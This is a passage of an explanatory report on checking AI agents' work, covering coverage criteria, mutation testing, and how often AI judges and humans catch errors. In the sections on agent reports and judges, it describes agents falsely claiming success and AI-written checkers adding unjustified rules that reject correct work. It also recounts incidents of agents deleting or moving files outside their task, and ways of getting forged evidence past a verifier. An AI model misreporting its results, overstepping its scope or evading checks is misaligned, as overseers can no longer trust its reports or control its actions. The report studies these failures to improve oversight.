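| 3 | Plain name | Delete | Locked | Sent twice |
| 4 | Accented name | Add | Present | Sent twice |
| 5 | Accented name | Update | Locked | None |
| 6 | Accented name | Delete | Absent | Stopped halfway |
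| 7 | Has open orders | Add | Locked | Stopped halfway |
| 8 | Has open orders | Update | Absent | Sent twice |
| 9 | Has open orders | Delete | Present | None |

Case 4 covers the accented name in a repeated request. Nine cases picked at random from the 81 would include that pair only about 65% of the time. The pair is much rarer in real work. If 2% of customers have unusual names and the agent sends 1% of requests twice, one request in 5,000 has both features. A reviewer would then need about 15,000 random requests for a 95% chance of seeing one.

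Pairwise coverage does not guarantee that every combination of three values is tested. No row in the table combines a deletion, an accented name and a repeated request, so the checks would miss an error that needs all three. Covering every combination of three values would take 27 cases. If nobody had thought to include accented names in the table, even covering all 81 combinations would not reveal an error that depends on them.

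These cases are easiest to use on a test copy before the real job. Afterward, the reviewer can only look for examples that occurred, and some combinations may have none.

### Steps that run but nobody judges

All the structural criteria above count a line as covered once the tests have run it in the required ways, even if no test checks the result. Tests that check nothing can therefore reach 100% coverage, as Hossain and Dwyer (2022) point out in *Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics*, a survey of criteria that avoid this problem.

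Suppose the transfer script copies names, phone numbers and marketing preferences in three separate steps, and the reviewer compares only the names. All three steps have run, but two of them don't affect anything the reviewer compares.

Checked coverage, which David Schuler and Andreas Zeller proposed in 2011, counts a line only if it runs and affects a value that a test checks. A tool records the run and works backwards from each checked value to find the lines that contributed to it. In the example, checked coverage would be one step out of three. Schuler and Zeller found that in seven Java programs, an average of 24% of the lines that ran had no effect on any checked value. When they removed checks from the tests, checked coverage fell more sharply than statement coverage.

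A similar measure, state coverage, shows whether the tests check the data that a program changes. Vanoverberghe and colleagues used it to find unchecked data in two libraries. Adding 33 checks to one exposed five new bugs, while adding 22 to the other exposed none. In a later experiment with people writing tests, they found no significant link between state coverage and the number of faults detected, so a high score doesn't guarantee that tests will find faults either.

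Tests that meet MC/DC can also miss errors, because a condition may change a decision and a later step may mask the difference. Observable MC/DC, which Whalen and colleagues proposed in 2013, also requires the effect to reach something the test checks. They tagged each condition's value and followed the tag through the program. When tests checked only the final outputs of four systems from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, those that met Observable MC/DC detected a median of 17.5% more planted errors than those that met ordinary MC/DC, and up to 88% more.

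The size of the benefit depends on which values the tests check. Hossain and Dwyer report a later study in which adding the same requirement to several criteria raised detection by an average of 126% for tests that checked only outputs, but by 12% for tests that checked every internal variable.

None of these criteria shows that the check itself is good enough. The step that copies phone numbers would count as covered even if the only check were the 11-digit rule, which all 300 wrong numbers satisfy.

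### Does high coverage mean that the checks find more errors?

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied this question in five large Java programs, the largest with 724,000 lines. They randomly drew 31,000 sets of tests from those the developers had written, with 1,000 sets of each size for each program. They then used a tool to plant small errors in the programs and counted how many each set detected.

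Test sets with higher coverage detected a larger share of the errors, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95 across the programs and three coverage criteria. But larger sets naturally cover more and detect more errors, and among sets of the same size the correlation was always lower. It fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, a library that handles Microsoft documents, and to almost zero for Joda Time, a library for dates.

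Inozemtseva and Holmes also measured detection using only the errors in code that each test set had run, which is closer to a reveal rate. The correlation between this measure and coverage was generally low once they accounted for the size of the set. In the database program HSQLDB, it was −0.35 even before this adjustment, because the sets with high coverage ran a lot of code without detecting many of the errors in it.

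Stronger criteria made little difference, since all three ranked the sets in almost the same order. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that low coverage helps find neglected parts of a program, but high coverage is not evidence of good tests. Their method can't measure errors that all the developers' tests miss, because it treated those errors as harmless changes and left them out. In one program, such errors made up 35% of the planted errors.

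Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, object to holding the number of tests fixed. Developers add tests to exercise more of the program, not to reach a set number, so size and coverage rise together. Comparing equal-sized sets will therefore make coverage look less important.

They also found a statistical trap in studies of single faults, where each set of tests either finds the fault or doesn't. The correlation between a yes-or-no result and a normally distributed score cannot reach 1. If a share *p* of the sets finds the fault, the highest possible value is

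*r_max = exp(−z²/2) / √(2πp(1 − p))*

where *z* is the point on the standard normal curve with a share *p* above it. The maximum is about 0.80 when half the sets find the fault and 0.58 when 90% do. One real fault in the study was visible to 23 of 6,068 tests, and a random tenth of the tests included at least one of those 23 about 91% of the time. Even a perfect coverage measure would then look only moderately useful.

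This formula doesn't overturn the 2014 result, because Inozemtseva and Holmes measured what share of many errors a test suite detected, not whether it detected one particular error. The objection to holding size constant is more relevant to their study.

In their own experiment, Chen and colleagues used 231 real faults. They added existing tests one at a time, keeping a test only if it exercised something new, and compared the resulting set with the same number of randomly chosen tests. On average, the tests chosen for coverage were more likely to detect the fault. These tests did at least as well as tests chosen to detect more planted errors, until coverage was complete. The best approach was then to switch to using planted errors to choose further tests. Coverage was a poor guide to which tests were redundant. When the researchers discarded tests that added no coverage, the remaining ones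 detected substantially fewer faults.

Coverage therefore seems better for choosing the next case than for grading a finished check. A reviewer who can open one more file should prefer one that the agent handled differently from those already opened. But opening a file of every type doesn't show that the agent handled each type correctly.

### When classes beat random choice

For *n* cases picked at random, the detection formula is the same as before. With *θ* as the share of all cases on which the check would show an error, it is

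*P(random) = 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ*

Suppose the tester divides the cases into *k* classes and picks *nᵢ* at random from class *i*, where the check would show an error on a share *θᵢ*. The chance is then

*P(classes) = 1 − (1 − θ₁)^n₁ × (1 − θ₂)^n₂ × … × (1 − θₖ)^nₖ*

Hamlet and Taylor ran simulations, following earlier work by Duran and Ntafos, and found that using classes had a surprisingly small advantage over random testing. In one case, 32 random tests were as effective as 25 tests that each came from a different class. Across their variations on the earlier model, random testing was always at least 80% as effective as using classes. They concluded that classes help when the tester takes more cases from the places where failures are likely.

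In the customer example, the chance of finding an error depends heavily on being right about those places. The old system has 2,000 customers with unusual names and 98,000 with ordinary ones. The agent lost 400 customers, and a reviewer looks up 200 names from the old system. The last two columns give the chance that the reviewer finds at least one lost customer.

| How the reviewer picks 200 names | All losses among unusual names | All losses among ordinary names |
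|---|---|---|
| At random from the whole list | 55% | 55% |
| 4 unusual, 196 ordinary | 59% | 55% |
| 20 unusual, 180 ordinary | 99% | 52% |
| 100 unusual, 100 ordinary | Nearly 100% | 34% |
| 190 unusual, 10 ordinary | Nearly 100% | 4% |

With 100 names from each class, a reviewer who suspects the right customers is almost certain to find a loss:

*1 − 0.8¹⁰⁰ × 1¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1*

If the losses are among the ordinary names, the same plan does worse than random choice:

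*1 − 1¹⁰⁰ × (1 − 400/98,000)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.34*

The mathematical comparison of the two methods goes back to Weyuker and Jeng (1991), who proved in *Analyzing partition testing strategies* that sampling by class is never worse than random choice if all the classes are the same size and the tester takes equally many cases from each. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001), in *Proportional sampling strategy*, describe a more general rule, which is to take cases from each class in proportion to its size. This is the only plan that can't do worse than random choice, wherever the errors are. The second row of the table follows this rule, and it gains very little.

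An easy way to apply the rule is to split the list into equal blocks and pick one case at random from each, such as one name from every 500. Chen, Tse and Yu report that in a test on programs with planted errors, this improved on random choice by about 7.5% on average and 27% at best.

The third row is probably the best plan. Moving 16 lookups to the suspicious names raises the chance of finding losses there from 59% to 99%, and if the suspicion is wrong, the chance of finding losses drops by only three percentage points. More generally, a small extra sample from a suspicious class is worthwhile when an error there would affect a large share of its members.

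The reviewer shouldn't combine the results into a single error rate, because unusual names make up one in ten of the sample but only one in 50 of the list. If all 200 lookups showed no errors, the 95% upper limit on the error rate would be about 1.7% for the ordinary names and 14% for the unusual ones.

### Coverage of an agent's run

Xu and Tao (2026) offer some direct evidence about coverage from tests of a program that keeps the messages in an agent's chat sessions up to date. Their first eleven checks included two on repeated messages, which should not change the conversation. When they removed the step that recognises repeats, all eleven checks still passed. In the two checks on repeats, another safeguard rejected the messages by their sequence numbers, and writing the same message twice would have left no trace anyway.

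Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) addresses the same problem within a single line of code. To test one safeguard, the tester needs a case that the other safeguards let through. For example, an agent might be required to ask before deleting files and also lack permission to delete them. If it tries to delete a file and fails, that doesn't show that both protections work. A tester can check whether the agent asks first by giving it permission to delete files in a disposable copy.

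Xu and Tao used seven features of the inputs to explain the errors their checks had missed, but they listed those features after studying the errors. Their experiment also concerns the software around an agent, so it is only indirect evidence about reviewing an agent's work.

A reviewer could make three lists from the log and a before-and-after comparison. The first contains the resources the agent touched, such as database tables, folders and email accounts. The second contains each kind of irreversible action, such as deleting, overwriting, sending and paying. The third contains the error paths, meaning every command that failed or ran again and what the agent did next.

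Each list would have pointed a checker to the damage in an incident described earlier. The agent that followed pointers out of its test folder touched files it should have left alone. The one that ran out of disk space permanently deleted the only copy of an experiment. Gemini CLI failed to create a folder and then moved files as if the folder existed.

These entries are often few enough to check completely. Suppose a run has 300 actions, including six deletions, one email and three failed commands. Reading all ten takes half as long as reading 20 random actions, which would probably include at most one of them. If a run had 600 deletions, checking one would satisfy a rule that requires checking one action of each kind, but would be weak evidence about the other 599.

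These lists leave out whatever the agent failed to do, so the reviewer also needs a list of what the user requested. The reviewer can then look for requests with no matching action, which may be unfinished work, and for actions the user didn't request, which may be side effects.

The idea behind checked coverage is useful here too. If an agent changed 12 database tables and the reviewer's comparisons depend on only nine of them, the other three could contain anything and the check would still pass. The reviewer can list those three tables without knowing the right answers, and can look at them next.

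## Planting errors in the work to see whether the checks notice

A reviewer can look at every table an agent changed and still not know whether they would have noticed an error. They can find out directly by adding an error on purpose and running the checks. Programmers call this mutation testing. A mutant is a copy of a correct program, or of other correct work, with one deliberate error. *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) proposed the idea to help programmers choose better tests.

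### One change at a time

The tester copies work that passes all the checks, changes one small thing in the copy, and runs the checks on this "mutant". If any check fails, the checks have "killed" the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant has survived and the tester tries to find out why. The tester then throws the copy away and starts again with a different change.

*Lecture 2*, from a course on software engineering, uses a program that returns the smaller of two numbers. The program returns the first number if it is less than the second, and otherwise returns the second. The test runs it with 1 and 2 and expects 1.

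If the tester changes "less than" to "greater than", the program returns 2 and the test fails. The test also fails if the tester removes the comparison, so that the program always returns the second number. A test with 2 and 1 would miss that error, because the second number is the smaller one.

Now suppose the tester changes "less than" to "less than or equal to". This matters only when the two numbers are equal, and then it makes no difference which one the program returns. No test can kill this mutant, because it behaves exactly like the original. Testers call it an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the kill rate:

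*kill rate = K / (M − E)*

Here *M* is the number of mutants, *E* is the number of equivalent mutants, which make no difference, and *K* is the number the checks kill. If a tester plants 50 errors and the checks kill 36, 14 survive. If five of those are equivalent, the kill rate is 36/45, or 80%. A tester who dismissed all 14 as equivalent without examining them would report 100%.

### Four planted errors in the customer records

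Suppose the reviewer has a correct transfer of 1,000 customers in a disposable copy of the new system. They make four mutants. The first is missing a customer, the second has two customers' phone numbers swapped, the third lists one customer twice, and the fourth has a changed price in the product table, which the transfer should not have touched.

The table shows how three checks would do against the planted errors. Both lookups compare every field and stop at the first match. All the checks cover every customer, so a planted error can't go unnoticed because the sample happened to miss it.

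| Planted error | Count the customers in both systems | Look up each new record in the old system | Look up each old record in the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a customer | Killed | Survived | Killed |
| Exchange two phone numbers | Survived | Killed | Killed |
| Add a second copy of a customer | Killed | Survived | Survived |
| Change a price in the product table | Survived | Survived | Survived |

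No single check catches more than two of the four planted errors. The count and the lookup from the old system together catch three. Adding the other lookup catches no more, because if every old customer has a match and the counts agree, the new system can't contain any extra customers.

None of the three checks catches the changed price, because they cover only customer data. The reviewer now knows that the checks miss damage elsewhere, and can add a before-and-after comparison of the whole database. Abrich found the duplicate problem in AppWorld's tests in much the same way, by repeating a write in runs that were otherwise correct.

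Swapping the phone numbers of a couple who share a landline would leave the data unchanged (an "equivalent mutant"), so the reviewer has to choose two customers with different numbers.

A reviewer can also estimate the reveal rate by planting errors, provided the affected records are in the sample. If they delete one customer out of 100,000 and look up 200 names at random, the deleted customer almost certainly won't be among them, so a missed error says little about how well the lookup works. If they instead plant 40 wrong phone numbers in records that the check will examine, and it catches 30, the reveal rate for errors like these is about 75%. A clean sample of 200 would then support an upper limit of 2% on such errors, rather than the 1.5% it would support if the check caught every one.

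### Why small errors might be enough

Real errors are often larger and messier than a single wrong digit. Mutation testing relies on two assumptions to address this. One is that, in many cases, tests that uncover simple errors also uncover much more complex ones, which DeMillo and colleagues call the coupling effect. For example, a count that reveals one missing customer will also reveal 400 missing customers.

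The qualification "in many cases" matters because a count can reveal a lost customer or a duplicated one, but not one of each, since the total stays the same. Errors that can cancel out are therefore worth planting both separately and together.

The other assumption, which Budd, DeMillo and colleagues make in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, is that the programmer is competent and understands the task well. If such a programmer writes a wrong program, it is still "close" to a correct one, so small changes to a correct program should resemble the programmer's mistakes.

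Planting only simple errors seems less safe when an agent did the work. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 619 failed runs by six agents that operate a desktop computer in *CUA-Recovery*. The agents' mistakes included choosing records from the wrong year and creating events in the wrong calendar application. A sales report made entirely from last year's orders may have no malformed values, and its totals will add up. A reviewer who plants only wrong digits won't learn whether the checks would catch such a report. To find out, they would also have to run the checks on a report made from last year's orders.

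### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014), in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, compared 357 real faults in five Java programs with about 230,000 mutants. For each fault, they built pairs of test sets from the developers' tests. The sets in a pair differed by one test, and only one set exposed the fault. If mutants are a good substitute for real faults, the set that exposes the fault should also kill more mutants.

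For 73% of the faults, the extra test also caught more mutants. Another 10% would have needed a new or stronger kind of mutant, such as one that swaps two inputs to a function. The remaining 17% had no corresponding mutant, in some cases because the repair had changed the whole algorithm or deleted code. In 258 of the 480 pairs, the extra test didn't increase statement coverage, so coverage could not have shown which set of tests was better.

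Test sets that caught more mutants (errors planted in code) also tended to find more real faults, and this link was stronger than the one between statement coverage and real faults found. In 2018 Mike Papadakis and colleagues reported that the link between mutants caught and real faults found became weak when they compared test sets of the same size. The sets that caught the most mutants still found significantly more real faults than random sets of equal size. So planted errors are a good guide to which checks to add, but catching 80% of them doesn't mean the checks will catch 80% of real errors.

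Most mutants are also unlike any particular real fault. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) examined 32,002 mutants of 31 types alongside 144 real faults. Only about 10% of the mutants were strongly coupled to a real fault, though 51% of the faults had at least one such mutant. Planting thousands of random changes therefore wastes a lot of effort.

Andrews (2005) found that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones, while mutants made by mechanical rules were similar to real faults. This may be because people who try to invent a good error choose one that is especially hard to spot. The kill rate would then understate how well the checks catch real errors, which is safer than overstating it. Language models may be able to write more realistic errors. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) cites evidence that their mutants often break the same tests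 as real vulnerabilities do.

Planted errors can differ in kind from the errors agents actually make. Hu and colleagues traced 57.3% of the failures they analysed to planning or perception and only 19.1% to execution, such as a click in the wrong place. They estimate that execution errors make up 71.2% of the errors in GUI-Reflection, an earlier dataset made with planted errors. Wrong clicks are easy to plant and usually show up at once, so checks that catch them may be much worse at catching a quantity that an agent has misread and used in an order.

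### A set of checks that passed the usual validation

Xu and Tao ran their experiment on the chat-session program described earlier, which has to show the right conversation even when messages arrive late, twice or in the wrong order.

People usually validate such checks by running them on a version they believe is correct, which should pass, and on one they know is broken, which should fail. Xu and Tao's checks met this standard. The correct version passed all eleven checks. The broken version, which had six kinds of fault at once, failed eight, and one check could not run on it.

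A version with six faults can fail because of any of them, so its failure doesn't show that the checks would detect each one alone. Xu and Tao made five more versions with one fault each. One was the mutant described earlier, which had lost a safeguard. All eleven checks missed the loss, partly because a second safeguard, based on sequence numbers, masked it.

*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (2026) describes the same obstacle. One remedy is to disable the second safeguard in both the original and the mutant and compare them. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of programs that check agents' work, used paired changes like this in 87 cases. Xu and Tao instead wrote a twelfth check, which sends a fragment of text twice with no sequence number. Without that number, the second safeguard can't reject the repeat, so the text appears twice.

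The twelve checks caught all five errors that Xu and Tao had planted themselves, but that wasn't much of a test, because they had written the twelfth check to catch the one the other eleven missed. So they froze the checks, recorded a hash to show that nobody had altered them, and then got ten new errors from an outside reader who was trying to get errors past the checks. The reader knew the checks' titles and how the system worked, but had not seen the test inputs. Xu and Tao ran the checks once, and the checks caught five of the ten errors.

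The table gives the reasons the other five survived, which Xu and Tao found by comparing internal states step by step.

| Error that survived | Why the checks missed it | New input that exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Session names that differ only in capital letters count as the same | Not activated: no test used two such names | A name that differs only in capitals |
| An update with an equal version number can undo a finished status | Not activated: the test used a lower number | An update with an equal number |
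| A late acknowledgement overwrites a more detailed status | Not activated: no acknowledgement came late | An acknowledgement after the event it acknowledges |
| The program recognises repeated messages but not repeated status events | Masked: its memory was wrong, but no status event came twice | A repeated status event |
| The program remembers only the latest event | Masked: no event came again after a different one | An event repeated after another event |

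A stricter comparison that checked the program's memory as well as the conversation on the screen could have exposed only the two masked errors. Xu and Tao instead added new inputs for all five errors and left the oracles unchanged, so any improvement had to come from the inputs. Before writing the inputs, they recorded which one should expose which error. All five predictions were right, and the correct version of the program still passed every check.

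The seventeen checks now caught all ten of the outside reader's mutants. Xu and Tao call this a repair result, not a second measurement, because they designed the five new inputs after studying the five survivors. It shows that their diagnosis was right, but not how many new errors the checks would catch. To estimate that, they would need another set of mutants, preferably from someone who hadn't seen the first.

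The original score of five out of ten doesn't measure how often the checks catch ordinary errors either, because the reader chose the ten mutants to be difficult. Ten is also too few for a precise estimate. Even if the mutants had been a random sample, the 95% interval for five out of ten would run from about 19% to 81%. If the improved checks killed ten out of ten new random mutants, the true kill rate could still be as low as 74%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

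Xu and Tao sorted their checks into five groups by the property each tests, but the groups did not predict which checks the outside errors would fail. For example, a fault in recognising repeats failed only a check on whether different update routes lead to the same result. Having a check for every kind of error on a list is therefore weak evidence that the checks will catch every kind.

### Errors planted in the middle of a long task

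Hu and colleagues planted errors on a much larger scale while building their benchmark. They joined short computer tasks into longer ones in which later steps depend on earlier results, and recorded the correct value at every step. Then they changed one intermediate value at a time, for example by moving a date by a day or a week or leaving a fee out of an amount, and ran the rest of the task after each change.

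In one round they made 17,857 such runs across 417 candidate tasks.

| What caught the error | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A check on a later step | 4,711 | 26% |
| The final check only | 823 | 5% |
| Only a comparison with the correct outputs and stored data | 6,394 | 36% |
| Nothing | 5,929 | 33% |

In the median task, 64% of the planted errors were detected. Hu and colleagues kept the 327 tasks in which at least half were detected.

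The step checks and final checks together caught only 31% of the errors. The researchers found the largest share only because they already had the correct outcome, which someone reviewing an agent's real work wouldn't have. The undetected errors left the final outputs and stored data correct, so they did no damage in those runs. Some of them may be equivalent mutants, in which case the 64% understates the kill rate.

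Even the 31% depended on changing the checks. Many of the original final checks only compared values from the same run. Suppose an agent has to find a hotel room's nightly price and book three nights, and misreads £190 as £90. A check that the total is three times the price will pass, because £270 is three times £90. Hu and colleagues replaced the intermediate values in their checks with the correct ones, so the total would have to be £570. Without this change and the comparison with the correct outcome, the median share of errors caught was zero, and only three of the 417 tasks would have qualified.

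They also counted the steps, each depending on the one before, between the changed value and the first check that failed. A related measure, which needs no planted errors, counts the steps between a wrong value and the first later step that uses the affected data. Hu and colleagues sorted their 477 finished tasks by the most common distance within each: one step in 120 tasks, two or three in 296, and four or more in 13. In the other 48, only the final check would reveal the typical error.

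Agents' real mistakes stayed hidden for longer, though the units differ because the researchers counted individual actions here. The median delay between a mistake and its first clear sign was 17 actions. Of the 602 failures that became evident during the run, 60% did so only at the last action. A reviewer who inspects a run shortly after a mistake may therefore find nothing that looks wrong. To test whether a check can catch such errors, the reviewer should plant one early in the task and let the later steps run before checking. A wrong value typed into the finished result hasn't had the chance to spread or disappear.

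### Planting errors in the check itself

When a program does the checking, a tester can also disable part of that program and see whether its tests fail. Hill (2026) did this in *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, using a program that checks whether a package of evidence supports the results its author reports. The program had 112 places where it could reject a package. Hill disabled them one at a time and ran all the tests each time. In 75 cases, about two thirds, every test still passed, so the disabled check could have stopped working without the tests revealing it.

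Hill had also prepared 16 falsified packages to show that the program could refuse bad evidence. On their own, these caught only 10 of the 112 disabled refusals. They could have caught 16 at most, because each package can expose only one disabled refusal, and only if no other refusal also stops that package.

Hill had earlier found four ways to get false evidence past the program. Fixing them did not improve the kill rate. The fixes added seven refusals, and the rate went from 37 out of 112 to 39 out of 119, but the tests still caught 37 of the original 112. Writing a test for each of the 75 survivors raised the rate to 112 out of 119. After more work it reached 143 out of 143, but this too is a repair result, because Hill wrote tests for refusals that had survived.

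Just after Hill fixed the four holes, the measuring tool had falsely reported that the tests caught all 119 disabled refusals. Two of the tests were already failing before Hill disabled anything, so the tool counted every disabled refusal as caught. It now stops unless the undamaged program passes all its tests. All these numbers come from one program, measured by the person who wrote it. The two-thirds figure is therefore weak evidence about other checking programs, though the mistake behind the false score is easy to make anywhere.

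A check can also catch every planted error by rejecting everything. Yin and colleagues asked 19 AI models to write programs that check whether an agent has completed a task, then ran the programs on 4,993 correct and incorrect solutions to 222 tasks. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79% to 96% of the incorrect solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the correct ones. In records for nine of the models, 88% to 96% of the rejections of correct solutions came from programs that had rejected every solution to their task.

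To correct for this, Yin and colleagues add the two percentages and subtract 100:

*score = correct solutions accepted + incorrect solutions rejected − 100*

A program that rejects everything scores zero (0 + 100 − 100). In the main comparison, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, accepted 67.4% of the correct solutions and rejected 94.6% of the incorrect ones, for a score of 62.1.

In one banking task, a program written by GPT-6 Astra allowed only certain actions and left out a harmless query that the agent was permitted to make, so it rejected all nine correct solutions. The model had tested the program on its own solution, but that solution didn't include the query either. Yin and colleagues examined 16 programs with unjustified rules. For eight, the only correct solutions the model had tested were ones that its rule happened to allow. For the other eight, no correct solution had passed before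 the model handed over the program. The researchers picked these programs to explain failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each problem is.

For a reviewer, this means running the checks on mutants and on several correct versions of the work. For the customer transfer, one correct version could store phone numbers in a different format, which an exact comparison would wrongly reject.

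Yin and colleagues also planted errors in the checking programs they used as a standard. They weakened one condition at a time, for example by making the program accept any value, and required each change to alter the verdict on at least one test solution. The test solutions exposed all 1,410 changes. Separately, they discarded 45 of their original 267 tasks because of faults in the existing checking programs or answer keys. In 35 of the 45, the checking program counted skipped tests as passes.

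### What it costs

The checks have to be run again for each mutant. This is quick if a program does the checking. Hill tested 143 disabled refusals in under six minutes on an ordinary Apple computer. If a person does the checking and takes an afternoon to read 200 records, ten mutants would take ten afternoons. A reviewer can reduce this time by planting errors only in records they are about to read anyway, as researchers do when they test human reviewers and AI judges.

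Working out why mutants survive usually takes more time than running them, because someone has to decide whether each survivor is equivalent. Google, whose researchers have followed almost 15 million mutants, limits this work by skipping lines of code where a mutant would be pointless. Its developers responded to mutation testing by writing more tests, and fewer mutants survived as a result. The researchers also studied serious bugs that Google had already fixed, and found evidence that mutation testing would have pointed to a missing test before the bugs were introduced.

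*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) describes ACH, a Meta tool that uses a language model to write new tests. ACH proposes a test only if it kills a mutant that no existing test kills. Nobody has to work out whether that mutant is equivalent, because no test can kill an equivalent mutant. Engineers still have to read the proposed tests, and they were more likely to accept one they considered irrelevant if it also increased coverage.

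A reviewer of an agent's work can do something similar on a small scale by planting an error and running the checks. If the checks miss it, the reviewer looks for a new check that catches the error and still passes the correct version, and keeps any they find. If they can't find one in a few minutes, they may move on to another error, but they shouldn't record the missed one as harmless. They should plant errors only in a copy and delete the copy afterwards, because a planted error left in the work is as damaging as a real one.

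### Errors nobody thought to plant

A kill rate covers only the kinds of error that somebody planted. One of the four holes Hill found by hand existed because the program lacked a rule against something it should have refused. Disabling existing rules one at a time could not have revealed the missing one. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, likewise found that the longest-lived silent failures in a working agent system were in places where no test ran.

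This objection has no complete answer, because nobody can list every possible error. Getting someone else to choose the errors helps, as Xu and Tao's results suggest. The checks caught all five errors that Xu and Tao chose themselves and half of those the outside reader chose. An agent that plants errors to test its own checks is in the worst position, because it will probably overlook the same things when choosing the errors as it did in the work.

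Past mistakes are another source of errors to plant. Just and colleagues made their faulty programs by putting real faults back into the repaired versions, and a reviewer can do the same with errors that agents are known to have made. For a coding agent, they could copy the project and empty a few source files, as Antigravity did, or delete a folder outside the one the agent was asked to change. For a transfer of customer records, they could remove some customers with accented names and see which of the usual checks detect the loss.

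## How well people and AI judges recognise errors put in front of them

A program that compares two phone numbers will detect any difference between them, but a person or an AI model may approve work even when an error is in plain view.

### The agent's own report

Reviewers often see the agent's closing message first. In the failed customer-service runs that Advani studied, the agent admitted the failure in 753 closing messages, falsely claimed success in 616, and was unclear in 361. A reviewer who relied on these messages would catch about 44% of the failures, or 64% if they also looked into every unclear message.

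An agent's claim of success is still some evidence that it succeeded. Across all 9,876 runs, 17.5% failed, but if every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 7% of all claims of success would be false.

The risk depends heavily on the model. False claims made up 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which writes out its reasoning before answering. In that reasoning, Advani mostly found arguments that the action should have worked, rather than checks of whether it had.

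The study's second set of runs comes from AppWorld, where agents finish by writing "success" or "fail" to a database. Two of the four agent designs wrote "success" in all 2,602 runs in which they reported a result, so their status is a blind check. The other two sometimes wrote "fail", but they wrote "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs that had a status (75.8%). The models in this set are old, including GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, so the percentage is weak evidence about current agents.

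An agent's report is a poor way to judge whether its work is correct, because the same process produces both. If a mistake leads the agent to treat a refund as complete, the report will usually reflect the same mistake.

### AI judges

A common remedy is to have a second model read the record of the run and decide whether the agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges and measured them by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take one false success and one real success at random. AUROC is the chance that the judge finds the false one more suspicious, with ties counting as half:

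*AUROC = P(false success scores higher) + ½ P(equal scores)*

Suppose a judge gives suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two false successes, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to three real ones. Pairing each false success with each real one gives six pairs. The false success has the higher score in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A perfect judge would score 1, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

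On 295 customer-service runs, the best result from any judge under any instructions was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the agent's closing message. Giving it the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not help.

Confident wording seems to have misled the judges. Advani also compared false successes with failures the agent had admitted. All these runs had failed, so a good judge should find both kinds about equally suspicious and score around 0.5. The judges scored between 0.18 and 0.30, which means they usually found the admitted failure more suspicious. So they were better at spotting the failures that a reviewer could have learned about from the agent.

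The best judge scored only 0.54 on AppWorld. Advani counts this as further evidence that judges fail, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because all 200 runs in that test had failed, half with a false claim of success and half with an admission of failure. A perfect judge would have called them all failures with equal confidence and scored 0.5.

Much simpler classifiers did better. They learn which words or sequences of actions tend to occur in false successes. On tasks that were not in their training data, one scored 0.83 for customer service and another scored 0.95 for AppWorld. The AppWorld classifier, too, was only separating false claims from admitted failures.

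If a reviewer checked the 10% of customer-service runs that the classifier flagged, those runs would include 72% of the false successes, and half would be false alarms. Advani gives 13% for the best judge, but the two percentages are not comparable. The published figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and nearly half in the judge's. Even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of the runs in its test could have found only about 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so it is fairer to compare the classifier's 0.83 with the judge's 0.64.

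The labels are also a concern, because Advani identified false claims in the customer-service runs by searching closing messages for phrases such as "successfully" and "I cannot". A person agreed with 91.5% of a sample of 200 labels, but the sample left out the unclear messages. A classifier could also score well just by learning the search phrases, though this doesn't seem to be the main reason for the high scores, because a classifier that never saw the closing messages did almost as well as one trained only on them.

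The classifiers did not transfer well between fields. Those trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, scored at most 0.71. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new field raised the score of one type of classifier to between 0.79 and 0.83. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. But checking the database for the refund is more reliable than using a classifier or judge that reads only the record of a run.

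### What one user noticed

*When Errors Become Narratives* offers some evidence in favour of human readers. Wu runs a personal assistant made up of about 40 scheduled jobs, which send summaries and analyses to a messaging app. Over eight weeks in 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automatic indicator looked normal. The system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks, nearly all of which kept passing. A person found roughly 70% of these failures by reading the assistant's messages as a user would.

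In one incident, a logging mistake put error messages where a model was supposed to receive notes. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the assistant sent it out as a routine report. Other clues were smaller, as when the user wondered why a message had arrived in two parts or noticed that the previous day's analysis had not arrived.

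The 70% figure can't show that people detect more errors than tests do, because Wu included only failures that had got past the automatic checks. The 22 incidents therefore exclude any errors the tests caught, as well as failures nobody has noticed yet. They also come from one system with one operator, who Wu acknowledges may be unusually attentive.

The case study suggests why human spot checks are worth keeping alongside tests. Wu reviewed 15 of the incidents and found that 12 had causes that no check had ever covered. A person can notice that a report looks odd without having written a rule for it beforehand. Wu now sets aside 30 minutes a week to read the output without fixing anything.

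This works only for damage that affects what the user reads. The longest failure in the study was a backup that had not worked for 60 days, and the assistant's messages could have looked normal throughout.

Wu also has a model read the previous day's messages. The model found real problems, including a fabrication, but it once reported that a message had been cut short when the model had only been shown part of it.

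### People checking a coding agent's work

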